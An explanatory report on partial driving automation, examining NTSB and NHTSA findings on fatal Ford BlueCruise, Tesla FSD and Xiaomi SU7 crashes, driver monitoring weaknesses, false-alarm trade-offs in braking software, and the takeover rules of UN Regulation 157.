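In San Antonio, too, another driver had just avoided the stopped vehicle, a Honda. She was driving a Chevrolet Cruze at 65 to 70 mph without cruise control, changed lanes quickly when she came upon the Honda, and then saw in her mirror the Ford hit it. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed in between, so the Ford was not directly behind her, and the Honda was not suddenly revealed to its driver the way the obstacle was to drivers on the Gothenburg track.

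The NTSB concludes that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. The argument is strong for San Antonio, because the woman in the Cruze had nearly the same view at a slightly lower speed and narrowly managed to avoid the hazard. It is weaker for Philadelphia. The driver of the Genesis missed the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road, so a sober person steering by hand could also have crashed there. The NTSB's conclusion about Philadelphia also relies partly on an attentive driver keeping to the speed limit.

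The two escapes show that a person could detect these obstacles in time. They are little evidence of how often attentive drivers succeed, because the last driver to pass a stopped car before a crash has always avoided it. The escapes also gave the Ford drivers a cue, since a car that suddenly changes lanes often has a reason. In San Antonio, the lane change may have come just before the second alert, while the driver was looking away.

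### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which Ford designed not to respond to a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph if the sensors had never detected that vehicle moving. Both Fords were traveling faster than that. Ford stated in the owner's manual that the system was not for crash warning or avoidance, but did not mention this limit there.

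Ford said the reason was false alarms. A sign, a bridge support or an overpass can look like a stopped vehicle to the sensors, and a car that brakes for one on a motorway may surprise the driver behind. Radar is good at measuring speed, which helps to pick out moving traffic. But speed doesn't distinguish a stopped car from a bridge support, because neither is moving.

High speed makes this harder because the software has to determine from further away whether an object is in the lane, beside it or above it. Gentle braking from 75 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 610 feet. At that distance, a traffic lane appears only about one degree wide. From 45 mph, the same braking takes 220 feet, and the lane appears nearly three times as wide.

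The rarity of stopped cars makes the problem worse. As an invented example, suppose a car passes five harmless stationary objects per mile and meets a vehicle stopped in its lane once every 50,000 miles. It then passes 250,000 harmless objects for every real hazard. Software that recognised every stopped vehicle, but mistook one in 10,000 harmless objects for a stopped vehicle, would brake unnecessarily 25 times for each time it braked correctly. That is one false alarm every 2,000 miles.

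A designer can require stronger evidence before the car brakes, which reduces the false alarms but makes the car miss more stopped vehicles or respond to them later. Uber faced the same choice when it delayed emergency braking in its test cars. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control avoids this kind of false alarm entirely but misses every vehicle that has been stationary since the sensors first detected it. A maker also has an incentive to risk misses rather than false alarms, because owners notice and complain about false braking, while a miss that the driver corrects looks like ordinary driving.

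The decision is defensible if the driver reliably catches the misses, but an owner has little chance of learning that he must. When traffic ahead slows to a halt, the car has detected it moving and can stop behind it. Below 65 mph, it may also brake for a vehicle that was already stationary when the sensors first detected it. After months of this, an owner expects the car to stop for stopped cars. He can't tell whether the sensors detected a stopped vehicle while it was still moving. In Koopman's terms this is a limitation, since the maker knows the boundary exactly, but it is not evident to the driver.

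Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that brakes hard when the driver does not respond to an imminent collision. It was switched on in both cars but never activated. Because a false emergency stop is more dangerous than a little unnecessary slowing, Ford required the combined camera and radar data to reach the highest of six confidence levels before the car would brake. In Philadelphia, the system registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level, and the camera detected no threat. Full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed by at most about 9 mph. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the NTSB does not know whether the driver received it. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored these data recorded nothing.

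Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. Its manual was less clear, stating that the system detected vehicles at any speed the car could reach, but separately warning that detection was limited at night for vehicles without tail lights. The Mach-E did well when safety organisations tested its emergency braking against stopped vehicles, but those tests were run at no more than 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe.

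The compromise between false alarms and missed hazards will shift as sensors improve. In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that requires most new cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the rule sets no minimum reduction in the impact. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph began to brake at the point where a car at 62 mph would have to brake to stop in time, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study of American crashes that the NTSB cites, this lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

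### A timer that a glance resets

Until cars can do this, drivers are mostly responsible for avoiding stopped vehicles on fast roads, and the driver monitoring system has to make sure they are watching the road. In the 2022 Mach-E, the system worked as follows.

1. A camera on the steering column estimates where the driver is looking. Only the windscreen counts as attentive, not the central screen, the instruments, the side windows or the footwells.
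2. After five seconds of continuous looking away, the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the first warning is visual only, and the chime follows three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the warnings become more urgent, with a continuous sound and an alert that he can feel.
4. As a last resort, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

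A forward glance of 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset the five-second timer. A driver could therefore look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. He would be watching the road for

0.2 / (5 + 0.2) ≈ 4% of the time,

or a little over two minutes in an hour. At 75 mph he would travel about 550 feet between glances. If a reset required a continuous look of two seconds, the minimum would rise to 2/7, or 29%.

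This is the least attention the timer allows, and most owners presumably give more. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for 20% of the last five seconds, five times the minimum. None of his glances at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, and each look at the road restarted the timer. The system therefore classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until the car hit the Honda.

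Five seconds is also long compared with the time a driver has to correct the car's mistake. At 75 mph, gentle braking for a stopped vehicle has to begin about 5.6 seconds before impact, and hard braking no later than 2.4 seconds before. That leaves the driver 3.2 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and to brake himself, and he could spend all of that time looking at a screen without triggering an alert.

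The NTSB wants driver monitoring to add up short glances over a longer period. It estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, and a European test protocol would count 10 seconds in 30 as distraction. It is less certain that another alert would have saved the Honda's driver, because an alert can make a driver look up without making him keep looking or expect a stopped car. The Ford's driver had received two alerts within 21 seconds, and soon after the second he was again looking mostly at the screen.

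The monitor failed differently in Philadelphia, where it classed the driver as attentive with high confidence because her face and eyes pointed towards the windscreen. Investigators later recreated her position in a parked Mach-E and found that the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. The camera measured the direction of her gaze but could not determine whether an object was blocking her view. Ford had also not designed the monitor to detect drunkenness or fatigue.

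### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and did not respond. It listed as contributing factors the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, possibly due to its driver's drunkenness.

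The NTSB listed the driver's alcohol use first among the causes of the Philadelphia crash, and said cannabis may have made the effects worse. It also cited distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise. The car had an optional feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. BlueCruise worked without this feature, and drivers who used it could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB infers that it was off, because even its most permissive setting would have held the car to 65 mph. At the 45 mph limit, Ford's rule about stationary vehicles would not have applied, and the NTSB thinks the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help.

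The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence for the argument about supervision, because drunk drivers who speed also kill people in cars without automation. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence, because the driver was apparently sober, experienced with the system and only slightly over the speed limit. The NTSB never interviewed him, so it inferred that he relied too much on the system from his glances, the alerts and his knowledge of the system. People also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, but someone steering by hand would probably have drifted out of the lane if he had looked away for half of the last 30 seconds, and the drift would have made him look up. BlueCruise removed that warning by keeping the car centred.

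The NTSB made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles only.

- Revise the driver monitoring system so that it warns about accumulated short distractions, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and times its alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as little as possible.
- Require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use (owners could switch it off, though neither driver had), and limit how far the speed-control feature lets the car exceed the speed limit, taking account of the system's capabilities, the traffic and the complexity of the road.

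The NTSB did not ask Ford to remove the 65 mph limit on responding to stationary vehicles or to explain it in the manual. Its closest recommendation was that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for all makers, including maximum speeds that reflect what their systems can do. It also gave Ford some credit for confining hands-free driving to suitable roads and for monitoring drivers with a camera instead of relying only on their hands. When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that both manufacturers and federal regulators had to make such systems safe.

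Ford pointed out in reply that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and promised to seriously consider the recommendations, Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism. Investigators found no mechanical defect in either car, and the cruise control, emergency braking and glance timer seem to have worked as Ford designed them. Their limitations were what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies. A car without defects can still have a design that leaves drivers to catch a hazard they are likely to miss.

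### How Ford learned of the crashes

Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum that Ford staff monitor. It found out about the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the NTSB, which had heard from a police officer asking about BlueCruise. The cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but Ford had not designed its data programmes to report crashes, and they did not transmit whether an airbag had inflated.

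The most important errors that supervising drivers miss end in crashes, and a carmaker cannot count crashes it does not hear about. This makes it harder to show that supervised cars are safe. No federal rule requires a car to record whether partial automation was on, and in the San Antonio crash, Ford's module failed to store what the sensors had detected.

The official crash counts are hard to interpret. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report serious crashes they know about in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Ford had submitted 35 reports, three of them involving deaths. Tesla had submitted 2,439, about 85% of the total for all makers. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems can explain a gap of that size, because Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents from data sent by the cars, while Ford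 relied mostly on drivers to report them.

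## Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised): many kinds of error in one system

Ford's BlueCruise works only on certain motorways, and in San Antonio and Philadelphia it made one known kind of error. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also a Level 2 system, but drivers can use it on most roads, including city and residential streets. It therefore must handle junctions, pedestrians, roundabouts and oncoming traffic, and it can make a mistake with any of them.

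### What the car does and what the driver must do

The driver chooses a destination and the car tries to drive there. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, the car follows bends, stops at traffic lights and stop signs, makes turns, and joins and leaves motorways. It changes lanes without asking the driver to confirm. Cameras on every side send images to a computer in the car, which runs neural networks that model the surroundings and then set the steering and speed. Tesla changes the software through wireless updates.

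Tesla asks for the driver's full attention. Before using FSD for the first time, an owner must watch a video and pass a short quiz. A camera in the cabin then checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and that a hand is free to take the wheel. Drivers who ignore repeated warnings lose the feature for the rest of the trip, and Tesla suspends it for a week after five such lapses. The details vary by country and software version.

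Tesla also tells drivers never to assume or predict when the car will stop or continue at a junction. This is hard to obey. If Koopman is right, drivers learn which situations the car handles well and relax in those, which amounts to predicting what it will do. A driver who made no predictions would have to be ready to brake at every junction, which is about as much work as driving.

### Why nobody can list the errors in advance

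Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* gives ten examples of situations in which the driver may have to intervene, such as turns across fast traffic, construction zones and debris in the road. It adds that these are "only a fraction of the possible scenarios" and that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions appear normal. A driver who sees a construction zone can expect trouble, but a swerve on an ordinary road comes without that warning and is a misbehaviour in Koopman's sense.

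Legal caution may explain some of this wording, but the list would be incomplete anyway. In a conventional program, an engineer writes a rule for red lights and a colleague can read it. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it learns in a very large number of numerical weights, and an engineer usually can't pick out a particular group of them as the rule for red lights. Engineers find out what the network does mostly by running it. Camera images vary with light, weather, angle and dirt on the lens, so any set of tests covers only a small sample of them. A network could handle ten thousand junctions correctly and fail at one where the sun is low behind the signal.

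Updates can introduce new errors, because retraining a network to correct one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. Software engineers call it a regression when something that used to work gets worse. NHTSA noticed that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure in its internal documents. In a letter sent on 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the agency asked Tesla to define the term and say whether the definition had changed.

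Rare regressions are difficult to find before release. Suppose an update doubles the frequency of one error, from once per million miles to once per 500,000. In 10 million miles of testing, the maker would expect 20 errors instead of 10. If it treated 16 or more errors as a sign of trouble, it would detect the doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. A hundred test cars driving 300 miles a day would need 11 months to cover that distance. A hundred thousand customers using the system for 30 miles a day would need a little over three days, but they would already be supervising the new version on public roads. Simulations and recorded drives help, mainly with errors that somebody has thought to check for.

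Cars of the same model may also behave differently. In tests published in the early 2020s, Mary Cummings and Ben Bauchwitz drove three Tesla Model 3s and found significant variation in alerts and driving, between the cars and between runs in the same car. The results show that one good run through a situation is little reason to expect another. They are not evidence of how well FSD drives now, because the tests used Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla system.

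### The errors by kind

NHTSA has two investigations of FSD. One began in October 2024 and concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust. The other began on 7 October 2025 and concerns traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The table combines the counts in two NHTSA documents, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). NHTSA has not published how many seconds the drivers had to react, so the last column gives rough estimates based on ordinary speeds and distances.

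| Kind of error | Reports | Warning to the driver | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a junction against a red light | 6 crash reports, 18 complaints, 1 media report | None, according to some owners | About 2 seconds from a standstill; 1.3 seconds at 30 mph |
| Enters an opposing lane, or turns the wrong way into a road | 2 crash reports, 18 complaints, 2 media reports | None, according to some owners | About 1.3 seconds before the car crosses the line |
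| Goes straight on from a turn-only lane, or turns from a lane for through traffic | 4 crash reports, 6 complaints, 1 media report | None, according to some owners | 1 to 3 seconds |
| Drives on when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view | 9 crashes | None, or an alert just before impact | About 1.5 seconds at 60 mph if a stopped vehicle appears 90 metres ahead |

The traffic-violation investigation covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA knew of 58 incidents when it opened the investigation, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the other incidents were complaints from owners, which the agency had not verified. Some owners described more than one kind of error, so the same incident may appear in more than one row.

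Four of the six red-light crashes injured somebody. In at least some of the six, the car seems to have stopped fully and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. This error must be particularly hard to catch. The stop gives the driver good reason to think the car recognised the signal, and when the car moves off, it seems to be responding to a green light the driver hasn't noticed yet. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and crossing traffic passes 5 metres beyond the stop line, the driver has about two seconds to check the signal and brake.

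A lane change into oncoming traffic also begins like a normal manoeuvre. NHTSA found that in some incidents the driver had little notice or opportunity to intervene. The agency wants to find out whether such unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision", which is a question about controllability.

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. It also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation, showing which signals and lane markings the software had recognised, what it planned to do, what alerts it gave, and whether it classed the driver as attentive. Unlike incident counts, complete answers would show which errors a careful driver can catch and which nobody can.

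Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and transport authority, NHTSA thought something about the junction might repeatedly trigger the error. The agency understands that Tesla has since taken action there, but it does not describe the fix. Before that, a local resident might have learned to distrust the car at that light, but a visitor whose car had stopped correctly at every other light would have had no reason to.

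### Glare, fog and a detector that can miss them

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. The Level 2 definition does not require such a detector, but without a working one, the driver would get no warning of the failure.

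In the nine crashes NHTSA reviewed, one of them fatal, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or the alert came only immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports six possibly related crashes.

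On 18 March 2026, NHTSA raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

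A car braking from 60 mph at 7 metres per second squared needs about 51 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds without braking. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the alert has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle. The software must first detect the fog, determine that it matters and issue the alert, and any delay leaves the driver less time. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long each step takes and which conditions the system cannot detect.

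In a camera-only car, the detector has to judge the quality of the images largely from the images themselves, because the car has no radar to check them against. Washed-out pixels may mean that sun glare is hiding a lorry, or that the sky behind an empty road is bright. The conditions that make the cameras miss an obstacle can therefore also make the detector miss that the images are degraded. NHTSA considers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" relevant to the detector's design and has asked for everything related to it, but has not made its contents public.

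An unreliable detector can also do harm if drivers start waiting for its alerts. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers without a detector miss 10% of the errors caused by low visibility. With a detector, they miss only 2% of the errors it warns about but 60% of the rest, because they assume the cameras have a clear view when there is no alert. A detector that warns about 90% of the errors lowers the overall miss rate to 7.8%, but one that warns about half raises it to 31%. With these figures, the detector must warn about more than roughly 86% of the errors to lower the miss rate.

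Nobody outside Tesla knows the real figure, but NHTSA's account of the updates gives little reason for confidence. Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 Tesla announced another improvement, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes, but a year later NHTSA still did not know which cars had it.

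In another update, in 2024, Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver watching the road, as he should be, is less likely to notice a silent yellow message than a red one with a sound. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers. Perhaps too many false alerts had led owners to ignore them. The agency has also asked what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the software missed more real hazards as a result. Uber and Ford faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards.

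Drivers have also received contradictory information about these limits. Tesla warns in the manual that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. But NHTSA's letter quotes posts in which the company said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while the car drove, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA listed 15 such examples and asked whether each one implies more capability than the system has. Mixed instructions are unlikely to work better than the clear and consistent ones that many of the drivers on the Gothenburg track disbelieved.

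Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In July, AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) described both investigations and mentioned no recall from either.

### When the driver's own input is the failure

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The street has a 30 mph speed limit and ends at a junction where all traffic must turn right, but the car went straight on at more than 70 mph.

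Transport Topics (2026) reports that local authorities first said the driver-assistance system had been on, and that the family's lawsuit claimed it had failed to detect the end of the road. But the car's data showed that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), issued on 15 July. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had given the same account three days after the crash.

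Some news reports then overstated the finding. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) says that accelerating disabled FSD, but the NTSB wrote only that the driver overrode it. Tesla's manual lists the brake pedal and the steering wheel among the ways to switch FSD off, but not the accelerator. Tesla warns that if the driver presses the accelerator while the system is active, the car may not brake for obstacles and may ignore traffic controls. The software may therefore still have been steering, but it could not have made the turn. To follow a curve with a radius of 10 metres at 70 mph, a car would need a sideways force of about ten times its weight, and ordinary tyres can supply a force roughly equal to its weight.

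Nobody has established why the driver pressed the pedal. He told investigators that he had enabled FSD while changing the music on the car's screen and had then passed out, Engadget reports. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The searches suggest that he found the car too cautious, but they don't show what he was doing that evening. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

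With a further term for crashes of this kind, the simple model of error and oversight becomes

crash risk per mile = *e* × *m* + *h*,

where *h* is the rate at which the driver's own input causes a crash that the software would have avoided. People also press the wrong pedal or lose consciousness in ordinary cars, so the Katy crash does not show that automation raises *h*. But a driver using FSD has more ways to misunderstand what a pedal will do. Tesla's manual even suggests a light press on the accelerator to help a car that hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light, so the driver's foot has an approved use while the software is driving. A car with no pedals would avoid this problem, though its software would have to manage without help at the stop sign.

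In an earlier crash in New Jersey, a woman was doing her eye make-up on Route 206 with Autopilot on when her Tesla crossed into oncoming traffic and hit two trucks. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ Tesla driver did makeup on Autopilot before crashing into trucks*, police concluded that she had probably grabbed the wheel as she moved up in her seat, which switched Autopilot off and made the car veer. If so, she took over accidentally, without realising it.

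### The New Jersey median crash

The first account of another crash in New Jersey did not mention automation. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla travelling south on Route 55 in Vineland ran into the grass median, hit a tree and slid into the northbound lanes, where it struck an SUV and killed the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman, aged 68. 6abc's *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026) reported the next day that, according to police, the Tesla's driver had lost control.

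In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to an entry in NHTSA's database. Tesla had marked the 2021 Model Y's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", which means Autopilot or FSD was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. At 65 mph a car covers more than half a mile in that time, so the driver could have taken over well before the car left the road. He might also have taken over because the software was already steering towards the median, or he might not have taken over at all.

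The public entry is not enough to settle this. Tesla withheld the software version and its description of the crash as confidential business information, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (2026). The entry gives a speed of 37 mph, but the car may have left the road at a different speed. Until investigators publish the car's data, the crash is not evidence for or against FSD.

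On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed that the system was on. The same caution applies here as in the Texas crash, where the driver also blamed automation and the data did not support his claim.

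### Tesla's case, and the missing mileage

Tesla argues that an attentive driver with FSD is safer than a driver alone, and that frequent updates keep widening the difference. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports that the company has said both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers. Tesla has also posted that a computer never gets sleepy, and that its global fleet drives half a million miles, roughly a lifetime of driving, every 3.5 minutes. It concludes from this that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare.

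Software does not tire, and Tesla's whole fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes by the company's figure, or about 75 billion miles a year, so it meets rare situations daily. But that total evidently includes miles that people drove themselves, which can supply training examples but don't test how FSD would have responded. Tesla also has to find the relevant events in its data. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that involved the system, and the agency thinks Tesla may have under-reported some as a result.

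In the model's terms, Tesla claims that *e* × *m* + *h* is lower than the crash rate of people driving the same cars without FSD. Suppose those people crash once every 500,000 miles and *h* is negligible. If FSD makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, it lowers the crash rate only if drivers miss fewer than 2% of the errors. At one error per 100,000 miles, they could miss up to 20%. The claim could therefore be true even if drivers supervise badly, if the software errs rarely enough. Tesla publishes crash rates to support the claim, but those figures have their own problems.

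The NHTSA incidents cannot refute the claim either, because the agency has not published the mileage over which they occurred. Fourteen crashes in 100 million miles would be 50 times the rate of 14 in 5 billion. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints about traffic violations, up from 44 in October. The increase could be due to worse software, more users, or publicity that prompted owners to report older incidents. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla released an FSD update in the week the investigation opened, but without the mileage for each version, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new software ran red lights less often.

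The counts do not show which kind of error is most dangerous, either. Nine of the crashes happened in glare, fog or dust. If those conditions made up 2% of the miles driven with FSD, there would have to be 441 crashes in clear conditions for the rate per mile to be the same. The errors that drivers caught are also mostly missing from the counts, since few people write to a regulator about a car they stopped in time.

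The incidents establish that these kinds of error exist, that some recur in the same place, and that in some cases the driver received no useful warning. To learn more, NHTSA needs the data it has requested from Tesla, including the miles driven each month with and without FSD. For each traffic-violation report, it also asked how far the car had already driven with FSD engaged, and whether the owner had bought the feature, subscribed to it or had it on a free trial. With these figures, the agency could test the argument about complacency directly. If growing trust makes drivers miss errors, long-standing users should have more crashes per mile than people trying the system for the first time, unless experience has also taught those users where the car goes wrong.

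## Handoffs with a warning: the 2025 Xiaomi crash and Level 3 cars

In the Tempe crash and the two Ford crashes, the drivers got no usable warning of the obstacle. An earlier warning should help, because the driver doesn't have to notice the car's error without help. How much it helps depends on how early it comes and what the car does while the driver responds.

### A few seconds' notice in Tongling

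On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway near Tongling, in Anhui, China, and caught fire. The three students inside died. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature for motorways. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic to the opposite side, according to Shen, in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*.

Xiaomi published a summary of the car's log, which Sun and Zhang (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, set out second by second.

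| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot switches on; speed 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Alert telling the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
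| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact |

The car was still travelling at about 97 km/h (60 mph) when it hit the barrier. The log records only whole seconds, so the time between the warning and the impact is known only to be roughly two to four seconds. The car covered about 60 to 120 metres in that time. The next table shows what braking at 7 metres per second squared from 116 km/h would have achieved over those distances.

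| Hard braking begins | Barrier 60 metres away | Barrier 120 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| At the warning | Impact at 51 km/h | Car stops after 74 metres |
| 1 second later | Impact at 92 km/h | Car stops 14 metres short |
| 2.3 seconds later | Impact at 116 km/h, before braking begins | Impact at 72 km/h |

Drivers take an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert, according to the NHTSA figure quoted in TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025). The driver in Tongling took over after about a second. But hard braking typically means pressing the pedal about 60% of the way, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, and she pressed it about half that far. The car lost only 19 km/h between the warning and the impact, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 metres per second squared. The warning made her act, but she still had to find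 the barrier in the dark, choose between braking and steering, and judge how hard to do either.

When she took over, the software also stopped controlling the car. Xiaomi's log does not show how hard the software would have braked if she had left the controls alone, so it is unclear whether taking over made the impact more or less severe.

Automatic emergency braking did not help either. According to TechNode, Xiaomi told the press that the system could brake for a stationary vehicle at night from up to 120 km/h but did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails. The reason was the risk of false braking, as it was for Ford.

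The warning came late largely because the car could not detect obstacles far enough ahead. The standard SU7 had cameras and a radar but no lidar. An industry source told KrASIA that systems of this type detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway, but become much less reliable beyond 60. At 116 km/h, the car covers 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 100 metres in 3.1. Changing the sound or wording of the alert could not have given the driver more time than that. A person watching the road might have seen the barrier, or signs for the diversion, much earlier, but this cannot be determined from a log of alerts and pedal positions.

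The authorities in Tongling set up an investigation team, but no official finding on the cause appears to have become public, so the account still rests mainly on Xiaomi's data. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a wireless software update because the driver-assistance software might not handle extreme scenarios effectively, according to S&P Global's *Xiaomi EV recalls SU7 EVs due to driver assistance software flaws*. The recall concerns the same kind of weakness as the crash, but it does not establish what caused the crash. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators also moved to tighten the rules for driver assistance.

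TechNode notes that a Chinese government guideline from September 2024 had already suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. The guideline didn't help in Tongling because a Level 2 car doesn't have to give any warning. Ten seconds is part of a binding rule for some Level 3 cars.

### What the car must do with the ten seconds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph), but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

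While the system is on, it has to do all the driving and handle every situation, including its own failures. When the driver has to take over again, the handoff goes as follows.

1. The car issues a takeover request that the driver can see and also hear or feel. At the same moment it switches off films and anything else unrelated to driving on its own screens.
2. It carries on driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
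3. After four seconds at the latest, the request becomes more insistent and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
4. If the driver has still not responded, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

When a driver grabs the wheel in response to the request, the car must confirm that he is paying attention before it ends the automation, for example by checking that he is looking mainly at the road. This confirmation isn't required if he steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough to override the automation.

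If a handover is known in advance, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or bad weather, the car must request the handover as soon as it detects the problem. The distances below are calculated from the regulation's figures.

| | At 95 km/h (59 mph) | At 130 km/h (81 mph) |
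|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 264 metres | 361 metres |
| Further distance to stop at 4 metres per second squared | 87 metres | 163 metres |
| Total | 351 metres | 524 metres |
| Least distance at which the sensors must detect a road user | About 83 metres | 150 metres |
| Time to cover that distance | 3.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds |

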